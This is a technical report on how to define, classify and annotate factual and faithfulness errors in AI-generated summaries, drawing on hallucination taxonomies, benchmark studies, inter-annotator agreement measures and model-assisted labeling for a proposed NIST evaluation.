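Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known division of errors in summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They call a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information in the document, while an extrinsic one adds information the document doesn't contain. One of the articles they used was about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London against Sadiq Khan. A system that called Khan a "former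 London mayor" made an intrinsic error by wrongly combining names and offices from the article. Another system made an extrinsic error by changing Goldsmith's first name to "Nigel", which appears nowhere in the article. In the bridge example, "seven councillors voted against" would be an intrinsic error and the $12 million an extrinsic one.

Other researchers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the document and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the document. The two definitions usually agree, but they classify "8 votes to 1" differently. It contradicts the report, so it is intrinsic in the later sense, but its numbers are not in the report, so it looks extrinsic in the original sense, like "Nigel". Conversely, Maynez and colleagues classed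 "former London mayoral candidate" as intrinsic, although the article neither confirms nor contradicts it, which would make it extrinsic in the later sense.

Contradiction is the better criterion for a public test because an annotator can see whether a sentence conflicts with a document but can only guess where the generator got its material.

### True additions

Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators mark unsupported content in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. The summaries came from four systems and from BBC journalists. The annotators found unsupported content in 73% to 79% of the machine summaries, depending on the system, and in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, so a strict test of faithfulness would have ranked the journalists below the best system. The journalists' summaries contained so much unsupported content because they were the opening sentences of the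 articles, which the dataset's makers had removed and used as model summaries. An opening sentence often contains a fact that the rest of the article does not repeat.

People and machines presumably differed in whether their additions were true. Annotators checked the machine summaries against Wikipedia and Google and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were factual and did not check them. They concluded that hallucinations are acceptable if they are correct and improve the summary, but acknowledged that researchers had reached no consensus. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise noted that true additions could improve summaries, and that few researchers had tried to evaluate them.

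In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) argued for tolerating details that are correct but missing from the source. Their example was a report that mentioned only "Mr Juncker". A system's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which was correct at the time and helpful to anyone who did not know the name. They then labeled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries by BART, then a leading summarization model.

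| Label | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Not in the article, but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Not in the article, and not shown to be true | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misrepresents the article | 55 | 1.9% |

So about half of the added items were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues had found fewer than one in ten extrinsic hallucinations to be correct. BART was a stronger model, but Cao and colleagues also judged each item separately, while Maynez and colleagues accepted a summary as factual only if everything in it was true. One of the summaries Maynez and colleagues give as an example correctly adds that the mayoral election took place in 2016 but names a nonexistent candidate, "Zac Goldwin". Under their rule, the summary counts as false despite its true addition. Cao and colleagues also labeled an item non-factual when they found nothing online to prove or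 disprove it, so their 14.8% includes some items whose truth is unknown.

There are good reasons to be less tolerant of true additions in a test like NIST's. An analyst who cites the source articles as evidence that the old bridge closed in 2019 will be citing articles that don't contain that fact, even though it is true. A generator that adds facts from memory will also sometimes add false ones. A fair compromise is to label true additions separately and let users of the results decide how to treat them.

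AI judges find this label hard to apply. Qi and colleagues built a test set of 1,336 summaries, divided roughly equally into correct summaries, summaries with a true addition and summaries with a false one. They made the additions by inserting descriptions from the database Wikidata. In a summary of a court case, for example, they described Belfast as "a city of the United Kingdom" in one version and "a city in America" in another. One of their judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had to sort the summaries into the three groups. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases a judge finds with how often it is right, was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. Letting it look up evidence in the article and then in a knowledge base raised the score only to 0.50.

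The researchers examined 30 mistakes that GPT-4o had made when prompted to reason step by step. In 63% of them, it had labeled an altered summary free of hallucination, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed that the article supported the addition. If a summary adds the country that Belfast is in, for example, a judge may accept the addition from its own knowledge even though the article never gives the country. GPT-4o is now old, and the inserted phrases are more uniform than natural errors. But Ding and colleagues saw a similar weakness in GPT-5, which often labeled sentences as faithful when they depended on outside knowledge.

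### Types of error

Some taxonomies describe errors in more detail. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) distinguishes seven types of error in FRANK, a collection of annotated summaries. The examples here apply these types to the bridge.

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The verb or relation | The council rejected the bridge. |
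| Entity | Who or what takes part | The mayor approved the bridge. |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner or certainty | The council approved the bridge on 14 May. |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | Two councillors voted against the bridge. They approved it on 4 May. |
| Discourse link | The order of events, or cause and effect | Work will start in autumn, and then the council will vote. |
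| Out of article | The article does not contain the information | The bridge will cost $12 million. |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to have a clear meaning | The bridge approved council have votes autumn. |

*FRANK* has "factuality" in its title but measures faithfulness to the article. Pagnoni and colleagues treat the article as the "world" against which a summary is true or false, so the correct statement about the bridge that closed in 2019 would also be an out-of-article error. Anyone who compares published results on "factuality" has to check whether each paper uses the word this way.

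The error types are useful for diagnosis because developers would fix them in different ways. In summaries of several sentences, the most common problems were wrong entities and unclear pronouns, while one-sentence summaries of BBC articles mostly suffered from outside information and wrong entities. The types are less suitable for scoring because people disagree about them. Three crowdworkers labeled each of 4,942 sentences, and 91% of their labels matched the majority on whether a sentence contained an error. When all three agreed that there was an error, only 74% of the labels matched the majority on its type. For example, the wrong vote count, "8 votes to 1", could be labeled as an error about the manner of approval or about the number of people on each side.

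### Claims that depend on background knowledge

Annotators also disagree about how much background knowledge a reader may use when judging a summary. Ding and colleagues give the example of an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who became the youngest person to "wear a green jacket" in 1963. A summary stated that he had won the Masters Tournament that year. Golf fans know that the winner receives a green jacket, so they would consider the summary supported. Other annotators might consider it unsupported because the article doesn't mention the tournament.

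Their benchmark, VeriGray, has an "Out-Dependent" category for such cases. In the definitions, *D* is the document, *E* is outside knowledge, *s* is a summary sentence, and ⊨ means "logically implies". Knowledge of the language itself counts as part of the document.

| Label | Definition | Bridge example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, and each event or relation in *s* has an equivalent in *D* | The vote was 7 to 2. | 61% |
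| Implicitly-Supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, but the reader must draw an inference | The bridge won by five votes. | 13% |
| Contradicting | *D* ⊨ not *s* | The vote was 8 to 1. | about 3% |
| Fabricated | *D* implies neither *s* nor its opposite, and *D* and *E* together do not imply *s* | The bridge will cost $12 million. | 12% |
| Out-Dependent | *D* does not imply *s*, but *D* and *E* together do | The bridge will replace one that closed in 2019. | 9% |
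| Ambiguous | *s* or *D* has several readings, which lead to different labels | The council approved work on the bridge in autumn. | under 1% |

Another label, "No-Fact", covers text that makes no claim, such as an offer to provide more detail. The ambiguous example is correct if it means that the work will happen in autumn, and wrong if it means that the approval happened then. In such cases, annotators keep the label for each reading.

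Two graduate students applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. They had to cite a reliable web page for every Out-Dependent label and evidence from the document for every sentence they called unfaithful. Several AI models then flagged possible mistakes, which the students reviewed.

How a test counts the gray cases greatly affects the results for good models. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences contradicted the source or were fabricated, and another 16% were gray cases, labeled Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. GPT-5's error rate could be about 6% or 22%, depending on whether the test counts gray cases as errors. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 32% of sentences were unfaithful even without counting the gray cases.

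VeriGray's categories still combine some cases that a factual stage should separate. "Out-Dependent" includes the green jacket, where outside knowledge helps a reader interpret the document and is usually harmless, and the old bridge, where it supplies a fact that readers cannot find in the document. "Fabricated" likewise covers two equally unfaithful claims, a cost that public records disprove and a cost that nobody can check.

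### Claims that a summary only reports

Source documents often contain other people's claims. Suppose a second newspaper gave the vote as 8 to 1, and a summary said, "One newspaper reported a vote of 8 to 1, but the minutes record 7 to 2." The summary includes the wrong count without presenting it as true. A checker that flags every claim that conflicts with the correct vote would still count this as an error.

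Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew an earlier finding for this reason. In the experiments, teams of three AI agents planned a trip, and one agent's instructions contained the wrong destination. When all agents could read each other's full output, the hallucination rate measured by an AI judge rose from 0.289 to 0.554, so the error seemed to be spreading through the team. Rodrigues then had three AI judges label each fact in the saved outputs as asserted wrongly, attributed to another source, asserted correctly or absent. In 49 of 50 outputs by agents that had read the wrong destination, the judges found that the agent had only reported it as someone else's claim. The rate still rose by 0.20 when every mention of a wrong value was counted, but when only the agents' own assertions were counted, the change was −0.02, statistically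 indistinguishable from zero. The new labels have no human validation yet, and only ten trials used full sharing. Even so, the size of the gap between the two counts is a warning for any test with 25 articles per topic, since those articles may well disagree with each other.

Attribution should not excuse every error, however. If a summary states that the mayor promised to finish the bridge by Christmas, someone must check whether the mayor made that promise. Ding and colleagues let a summary state the content of a clearly sourced quotation as fact but require it to express uncertainty when the source is anonymous. For disputed matters, requiring attribution in both cases would be safer, since a named person can also be wrong.

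### Three meanings of confabulation

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to the risks of generative AI, uses "confabulation" for errors of factuality, faithfulness and self-consistency. The term covers cases where systems "generate and confidently present erroneous or false content", as well as output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts the system's earlier statements in the same context. If a summary calls the council's vote unanimous and then mentions two opponents, it contains a confabulation that a reader can identify without the source report.

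Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they depend on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to generate the text. When asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data were wrong, systematic failures of reasoning, and "lies" in pursuit of a reward. In their view, these have different causes and do not belong in one category. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this narrow meaning.

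| What the generator writes about the bridge | Confabulation for NIST? | Confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| "8 to 1" in some runs and "7 to 2" in others | Yes, when it writes "8 to 1" | Yes, when it writes "8 to 1" |
| "8 to 1" in every run | Yes | No |
| The true fact about the bridge that closed in 2019 | Unclear, because the fact is not in the input | No |

The narrow meaning suits their detection method, which samples several answers and measures how far they differ in meaning. It would be a poor definition of error for a factual stage. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar pointed out that the method does not catch consistent mistakes, and called confident, systematic failures the most dangerous. Such failures may be common. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the sampled answers fell into one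 group of similar meaning for 39% to 99% of hallucinated queries, depending on the dataset. The 99% came from summaries of financial texts, although the grouping method may have overlooked small differences between long answers, such as a changed number.

In medicine, *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* defines confabulation as the production of false memories without intent to deceive. Patients feel certain of these memories and resist correction. Some philosophers object to the word "false" in such definitions. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that the same faulty process can produce a true statement by luck. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, proposes a causal criterion instead. Under it, a genuine memory depends on the past experience, so a different experience would have led to a different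 memory, but a confabulation lacks this dependence.

A summarization model might take the vote count "7 to 2" from the report it is summarizing or from its training data. An annotator would mark the claim as supported in both cases. To find out which source the model used, an evaluator could change the vote in the report to 5 to 4 and see whether the summary changes too.

### The dispute over words

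Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to "hallucination" because it implies seeing or hearing something that is not there, and a language model has no senses. They prefer "confabulation", which means making things up without intending to deceive, but concede that fewer people know the word. Commenters on NIST's guide objected that both "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines. NIST uses "confabulation" as its main term, but this does not entirely answer the objection because confabulation is also a diagnosis for human patients. Farquhar and colleagues agree that such metaphors need care, but think "hallucination" spread because it points to something important.

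*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) also favors "confabulation" for language models, but finds "hallucination" more fitting for speech recognition, where a program transcribes audio and sometimes produces words that nobody spoke. By that reasoning, "hallucination" has some merit for summaries too, because a summarizer works from an input and can report things that are not in it.

A third proposal is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Its supporters argue that this describes language models, because they are designed to produce plausible text. Critics can reply that developers also train models to be accurate and to follow documents. Either way, the word cannot serve as a label for errors, because it describes how a text is produced, and on this view even a perfectly accurate summary would be bullshit.

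For measurement, the definition of an error matters much more than the metaphor used to name it. "Hallucination" has come to include "almost every kind of being wrong", according to OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by Farquhar's research group. A vendor that reports a hallucination rate of 5% may have counted contradictions of the source, all unsupported claims, or only factually false claims. "Unsupported by the source documents" and "false as of 15 May" are clumsier labels, but two laboratories could apply them and get comparable results.

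### Errors and deception

None of these definitions should depend on what anyone intended. NIST's guide separates misinformation, which people may produce or spread by accident, from disinformation, where someone intends to deceive or cause harm. The 2026 Text Challenge will contain both. A generator might write "8 votes to 1" because a prompter asked for a convincing falsehood, which is deception by the prompter, or after a request for an accurate summary, which is an ordinary error. An annotator who sees only the text cannot tell which happened and does not need to, because the claim is false in both cases.

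Intention is still worth recording separately, as the challenge's "truthfulness" field does. NIST could then compare how often generators make false claims when asked to be accurate and when asked to mislead. Combining the two cases in one error rate would penalize a generator for following a prompter's instructions.

### When an omission becomes an error

Bernecker divides memory errors into omissions (forgetting) and commissions (false memories). In a summary, an omission can become a commission, because leaving out a few words may create a false claim.

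Most omissions in summaries are harmless. "The council approved the bridge" leaves out the date and the vote, but the report still implies it. "Work will start in autumn" leaves out that the work depends on a regional grant, so it turns a conditional plan into a firm one, which the report does not support. An omission leaves a summary with an unsupported claim when the source documents do not imply what remains. Otherwise, it affects only coverage.

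Whether a summary can safely drop a detail depends on the sentence. "The council approved the new steel bridge" implies "the council approved the bridge", so a summary can drop the adjectives. But suppose the report had added that no councillor from the north bank opposed the plan. Dropping "from the north bank" gives "no councillor opposed the plan", which contradicts the vote of 7 to 2. Removing a detail usually weakens a simple positive statement, but after words like "no", "all" and "every", it widens the group and strengthens the claim. Removing an "if" clause also strengthens a claim.

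Overgeneralizing is a common way to strengthen a claim. "The council supports new bridges" presents one vote as a general policy, and a summary of a medical study might change "the drug reduced pain in 40 adults" to "the drug reduces pain". Ding and colleagues cover these cases by telling AI checkers to accept a sentence that is weaker or less certain than the document, but to count one that is stronger or more certain as fabricated.

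A summary can also mislead when every sentence is true and supported. Suppose a council approved a new bridge, and the whole summary reads: "Two councillors voted against the new bridge on 4 May." Many readers would infer that the bridge had been rejected, or at least that its approval was in doubt. A checker that examines claims one at a time would miss this. Annotators can catch it only by reading the summary as a whole and asking whether someone who knew nothing else would be mistaken about the main outcome. They will disagree more about this than about a vote count, so misleading summaries should have their own label and not be counted as false claims.

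### A rule for annotators

An annotator could apply these distinctions in five steps:

1. Take one claim that the summary makes, and skip text that states no fact. If the summary attributes a statement to someone, check whether that person or organization made it.
2. If the claim has two reasonable readings that would lead to different labels, mark it "ambiguous" and record both labels.
3. Compare the claim with the source documents, using only knowledge of the language and simple arithmetic. Mark it "supported" if they imply it, "contradicted" if they imply the opposite, and "not found" otherwise. A claim that is broader or more certain than the documents is not supported.
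4. Look for evidence about the world as of a fixed date. Mark the claim "true", "false" or "unknown", and save the evidence.
5. After the last claim, reread the whole summary. If it would give a reader a false idea of the main outcome, mark it "misleading omission", even if every claim passed.

For a faithfulness score, claims labeled "contradicted" or "not found" are errors. For a factuality score, claims labeled "false" are errors, and the share labeled "unknown" is reported alongside the score.

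## Choosing documents and having people check the summaries

Two evaluators can use the same definition of an error and still measure very different error rates, because the result also depends on which documents they choose and how well people check the summaries. Published studies often omit the details readers need to judge either. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination, 31 of them on summarization. Researchers reported no measure of agreement between annotators in 27 of the 64, and they described any quality control, such as training or a trial run, in only 22.

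### Choosing the documents

A generator may have seen old newswire articles and later coverage of the same events in training, and can then add facts from memory. If these facts are correct, they lower the share of false claims but raise the share of claims that the documents do not support. The generator may also have memorized a published human summary, which would make it look more accurate than it would be on new material. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, think it likely that many models trained on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, two widely used collections of news articles with summaries. They see promise in private test sets that organizers renew regularly.

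NIST is in a good position to use articles published after the submission deadline, because they cannot have influenced the sealed, normally offline systems in its 2026 challenge. But there is less evidence for checking very recent articles' claims against the world, so annotators would have to mark more claims "unknown". Waiting a few weeks before checking the summaries would help.

Longer documents seem to increase omissions more than errors. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) had people check 2,025 summaries by nine language models, and counted a type of text as short if it averaged under 900 words.

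| Source text | Summary sentences without factual errors | Key facts included |
|---|---|---|
| Short articles | 92.1% | 67.0% |
| Long articles | 93.1% | 31.7% |
| Short dialogues | 91.0% | 56.0% |
| Long dialogues | 88.0% | 44.8% |

This comparison mixes length with subject, since the short articles were news and how-to guides and the long ones were government reports, medical papers and science fiction. The models are also old. In the newer study by Liu and colleagues, AI judges rated human and model summaries of research papers for faithfulness on a five-point scale. Human summaries scored 0.26 points higher than model summaries for the shortest third of the papers and 0.57 points higher for the longest third. *LongNovel* (2026), a test set for hallucination checkers, isolates length better. It uses passages of fiction of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens (pieces of words),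 with a similar mix of error types at each length.

The number of documents matters separately from their total length. With several articles, a generator can combine details from different dates, as in the 2007 summary about the land mine treaty. Annotators also have more places to look before they can mark a claim "not found". If they overlook a supporting sentence, they count a supported claim as an error, so a large set of documents can inflate the measured error rate. NIST could measure the effect on generators by giving them one, five or all 25 articles on the same topic.

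Summaries are harder to check in some domains than in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Lee and colleagues' annotators reached 0.78 for everyday conversations and how-to guides, but only 0.42 for medical papers and 0.43 for interviews. Error rates for the harder domains are therefore less certain. An average over all domains also depends on how many documents come from each, so organizers should publish the error rate for each domain too.

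Organizers can also edit documents to make them harder to summarize accurately. Lee and colleagues took 25 booking conversations and replaced details such as phone numbers and addresses with placeholders. All six models tested became less faithful, by 1.0 to 3.8 percentage points, because they sometimes filled in wrong details.

For a test with 25 articles per topic, conflicting sources would be a more relevant difficulty. An organizer could change the number of casualties in one article and compare each generator's summaries of the original and altered sets. The instructions should define a good summary of conflicting articles. For sets of news articles, Liu and colleagues told models to give both versions of an important disputed fact and say briefly where each came from. Without such a rule, annotators would not know how to label a summary that gives only one of the two numbers, since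 one article supports it and another contradicts it.

Topics with planted difficulties need a separate score. If a generator gets 5% of claims wrong on ordinary topics and 20% on topics with conflicting sources, its overall error rate is 6.5% when a tenth of the claims come from the difficult topics and 12.5% when half do. Choosing naturally difficult documents also raises the overall rate. Lee and colleagues kept only 25 of 200 texts per domain, all of which had an error flagged by an automatic check in at least one model's summary. In *LongNovel*, half of the test summaries contain errors by design. Such collections are useful for comparing generators or testing checkers, but their error rates do not describe ordinary use.

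### Why annotators should check human summaries too

A generator's error rate is hard to judge without a human error rate to compare it with. If 10% of a generator's claims are unsupported, that is poor when the rate for skilled writers is 2% but good when it is 12%. Organizers cannot assume that the human rate is low, since more than three quarters of the BBC journalists' summaries that Maynez and colleagues took from XSum contained unsupported content.

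Annotators should check the human and machine summaries without knowing which is which. Otherwise they might accept a journalist's addition as helpful background but call the same addition a hallucination when a machine wrote it. Organizers should give all summaries the same length limit and formatting and show them in random order. Annotators may still recognize machine writing by its style, so it is worth asking them to guess who wrote each summary after they finish labeling, because the check was not really blind if most guesses are right.

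### The 2026 comparison of human and model summaries

Liu and colleagues ran a blind comparison of human summaries and those of five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The documents came from collections of Chinese web novels (CNNSum), research papers (SciNews), sets of news articles about the same event (DiverseSumm), conference talks (VISTA) and EU laws in 24 languages (EurLexSum).

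For each of 1,820 documents, three crowdworkers saw the source and six summaries in random order. Five summaries were written by models and one by a person, but the crowdworkers weren't told this. They ranked the summaries and rated each from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. They ranked the human summary above a given model's summary 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. When the five models judged the summaries, excluding their own, they ranked the human summaries above the others even more often.

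The researchers then ran four automatic claim-checking tools on summaries of 11,499 documents. The tools split each summary into claims and compared them with the source document and web pages. Human summaries scored higher than model summaries with all four tools, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 depending on the tool. A score is roughly the share of claims that the evidence supports, so a model summary with 20 claims would contain about one to three more unsupported claims than a human summary of 20 claims.

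By contrast, an earlier study by Pu and colleagues (2023) found that people preferred model summaries and concluded that conventional summarization research was no longer necessary. Liu and colleagues cite that study as also finding fewer hallucinations in model summaries, and cite Tam and colleagues (2023) for a similar result on factual consistency. Liu and colleagues argue that such results typically come from checking summaries only against the source document. In their view, human writers more often add background on purpose while models more often make things up, and a source-only check counts both as errors.

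They tested this by running the four tools again without web evidence. The table shows the average scores.

| Collection | Human summaries | Average of the five models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | 0.843 | 0.780 | +0.063 |
| SciNews | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |
| DiverseSumm | 0.816 | 0.751 | +0.065 |
| VISTA | 0.798 | 0.734 | +0.064 |
| EurLexSum | 0.850 | 0.787 | +0.063 |

Only SciNews fits the argument. Its human summaries are news articles that explain research to the public using background that is not in the paper. When the tools could also use the web, the human score recovered to about the same level as on the other four collections. On those four, people were ahead even when the tools checked only against the source, so checking only against the source cannot fully explain the earlier results. The quality of the human summaries may also matter, since the opening sentence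 of a BBC article was never meant to summarize the rest.

The table also gives a rough error rate for people. The tools judged 15% to 31% of the claims in human summaries to be unsupported by the source. Some of these claims are true additions, and the tools probably flagged others by mistake. All the tools relied on GPT-5.4, so their judgments are not fully independent.

Web evidence may also have favored the human summaries because they were already online. Those in SciNews are published news articles and those in EurLexSum are official EU summaries, so the tools could find a summary and use it as evidence for its own claims. This might explain part of the recovery on SciNews, but not the human lead when the tools had no web access.

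Memorized summaries are unlikely to explain the human lead either. Liu and colleagues had 81 crowdworkers write 120 new summaries without AI tools, allowing up to two hours for each. When people rated these summaries, the human lead in faithfulness grew on all five collections, for example from 0.37 to 0.45 points on SciNews. Developers have since released newer versions of all five models, so the gap may have changed.

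The paper also gives an example of what can go wrong without a blind check. Each of the five models wrote an abstract of the paper. The authors treated their own abstract as the correct reference and marked eight errors in the models' abstracts, including "eight metrics" where the paper has seven. In their own abstract, they wrote that human summaries are more reliable "particularly for claims involving reasoning or synthesis", but they reported factuality scores by tool, collection, model and language, not by type of claim.

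At least one of the eight errors is also debatable. Gemini wrote that models judging their own summaries mainly inflate their scores for informativeness and faithfulness. The authors marked this as wrong and gave coherence and conciseness as the correct answer. But in their own table, the human lead shrinks most on faithfulness, by an average of 0.14 points, compared with 0.08 for coherence, 0.07 for conciseness and 0.06 for informativeness. An independent annotator who did not know the six abstracts' authors might have caught both problems.

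### From a summary to labeled claims

Annotators first split the summary into claims. Suppose a summary of the bridge report reads, "The council approved the bridge on 14 May by 7 votes to 2, and work will start in autumn." This sentence makes four claims: that the council approved the bridge, that it did so on 14 May, that the vote was 7 to 2, and that work will start in autumn. The date is wrong, and the last claim leaves out the condition about the grant. Half of the claims are therefore unsupported, whereas counting whole sentences would give an error rate of 100%.

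All annotators should work from the same list of claims, or differences in how they split the summary into claims will look like disagreements about facts. A program can make the list, but a person should compare it with the summary. Lee and colleagues found that one automatic method often produced overlapping or factually wrong claims, which led to further errors.

Next, the annotator finds and saves the source sentence that supports or contradicts the claim. Lee and colleagues made this easier by highlighting the 30% of source sentences that were most similar to the summary sentence. Highlighting saves reading time, but annotators may overlook evidence that uses different words, so they should search the remaining text before choosing "not found". Evaluators can also require generators to cite a passage for every sentence. Annotators then have much less to read, but the test also changes,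 because a sentence that cites the wrong article fails even if another article supports it.

The annotator then gives the claim one label for support and another for truth. At least two people should label every claim, without seeing each other's labels or knowing which generator wrote the summary.

Annotators should record the severity of an error separately from its label. Three levels would be enough for most tests. An error is minor if it would not affect what the reader needs to know, major if it gives a wrong answer to part of the reader's question, and critical if it reverses the main message or could lead to a harmful decision. The wrong date for the bridge would be minor for a reader who asked whether the council had approved it and major for one who asked when. "The council rejected the bridge" would be critical for both readers. Annotators therefore need to see the topic statement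 when they judge severity.

Finally, a third person adjudicates the claims on which the first two disagree. The adjudicator should see both labels and the saved evidence, but not the name of the generator. Adjudicating a random sample of the claims the annotators agreed on is also worthwhile, because two people can overlook the same error. Organizers should keep the original labels because they show how difficult the task was.

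### How much agreement is enough

The share of claims on which two annotators agree can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose they label 100 claims as follows.

| | Second annotator: wrong | Second annotator: correct |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: wrong | 5 | 5 |
| First annotator: correct | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 claims. But each of them marks 10% of the claims wrong, so they would often agree even if they chose the claims at random. Both would choose "wrong" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and "correct" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the expected agreement 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

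κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The low kappa reflects a real problem. Between them, the annotators marked 15 claims wrong, but they agreed on only five. The error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, depending on how the adjudicator decides the other ten.

Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If both annotators had marked 45 claims wrong, accepted another 45 and disagreed on the remaining ten, with each marking five of those wrong, they would have agreed on 90% of claims, but kappa would be 0.80. A test set with many planted errors can therefore produce a high kappa that the same annotators would not reach on ordinary summaries. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to such imbalances. For the 100 claims in the table, AC1 is 0.88 and kappa is 0.44. Because the choice of measure can change the result this much, organizers should publish the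 full table of counts.

How researchers select annotators also affects agreement. Liu and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of at least 0.70 for every collection and quality. They admitted only people whose ratings matched an expert's and excluded anyone whose ratings later drifted too far from the others'. This is reasonable quality control, but ordinary crowdworkers would probably agree less.

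### Crowdworkers, trained annotators and experts

Crowdworkers are usually the cheapest annotators per hour and the quickest to recruit, but many are unsuited to this work. Only 167 of the 787 people who took Liu and colleagues' qualification test passed. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive texts.

Trained annotators cost more but can learn detailed rules and stay with a topic. NIST trains the people who judge texts for its retrieval conference, TREC, and each works through one topic at a time. This saves a lot of reading when a topic has 25 articles, because someone who already knows the articles can check every summary of them. Trained annotators still make mistakes, as the TREC results show.

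Subject experts are most useful for technical claims and for finding evidence about the world. But when they judge faithfulness, their knowledge may lead them to accept a true claim that is missing from the documents. Liu and colleagues had five experts with doctorates each rate the summaries of 20 documents in their own field, then used these ratings to select crowdworkers.

Expert checkers do not always agree with each other. Lee and colleagues report an agreement of 0.40 among the linguists who checked meeting summaries for the TofuEval benchmark, and 0.65 among their own crowdworkers, who checked meeting summaries with help from an AI model. These figures do not show which group was more accurate. Costs are even harder to compare, because the researchers in 37 of the 64 evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed did not report what they paid.

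A rough calculation suggests that a mixed team of trained annotators and experts can cost much less than experts alone. If ten generators each summarize 45 topics and every summary contains 15 claims, there are 6,750 claims, or 13,500 judgments if two people label each one. At two minutes per judgment, the work takes 450 hours. If experts cost four times as much per hour as trained annotators, using experts for everything would cost as much as 1,800 hours of annotators' time. If annotators did the labeling and experts reviewed only the 10% of claims in dispute, the experts would need 22.5 hours, and the total would cost as much as 540 hours of annotators' time. Checking 5% of the undisputed claims would take the experts about ten more hours.

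### Letting a model label first

A language model can reduce this work by labeling claims before people see them. The danger is anchoring, where people stay too close to the first answer they see. High agreement cannot rule out anchoring, because people who copy the same wrong label agree perfectly.

Lee and colleagues measured how help from a model affected agreement between crowdworkers. Agreement was 0.28 when the crowdworkers saw only the highlighted source sentences, 0.55 when they also saw a model's label, and 0.63 when they saw its reasons as well. The researchers made 20% of the tasks attention checks with known answers to catch people who simply accepted the model's answers.

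The crowdworkers rejected 19.3% of the errors the model had flagged and found errors in 2.6% of the sentences it had accepted. The second figure may be too low, because people who trust a model may not look closely at sentences it has accepted. Measuring how many errors the crowdworkers missed would have required careful labels from people who had not seen the model's answers.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used people only to settle disagreements. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 1,835 news summaries that already had human labels. The two models and the existing label did not all agree in 283 cases, so people would have needed to review only about 15% of the summaries. Two adjudicators reviewed 141 of these cases and agreed with each other on 88% of those from one dataset and 83% of those from the other.

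| Conflict | First dataset (QAGS-C): adjudicators sided with the model or models | Second dataset (SummEval): adjudicators sided with the model or models |
|---|---|---|
| Both models against the human label | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| Only Gemini disagreed | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| Only GPT disagreed | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |

The results suggest that many of the old labels were wrong, but the design favored the models. The adjudicators, two of the paper's authors, saw the models' reasons and the exact words the models had marked as unsupported, but had no comparable explanation for the human labels. When the adjudicators could not agree, the researchers took a majority vote that included both models, so the models' votes counted in judging their own answers. The researchers also highlight a rise of 6 to 8 percentage points in three-way agreement between the labels and the two models. But they had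 reviewed only cases without such agreement, so the figure could not have fallen, and any error that the old label and both models had missed would have stayed in the data.

Other studies give more direct evidence of anchoring. Crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) moved toward a model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task, though the study did not test whether experts would do the same. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites an experiment in which incorrect labels from a model made people less accurate. This is a serious problem for a factual test because people would be most likely to miss the errors that the model missed.

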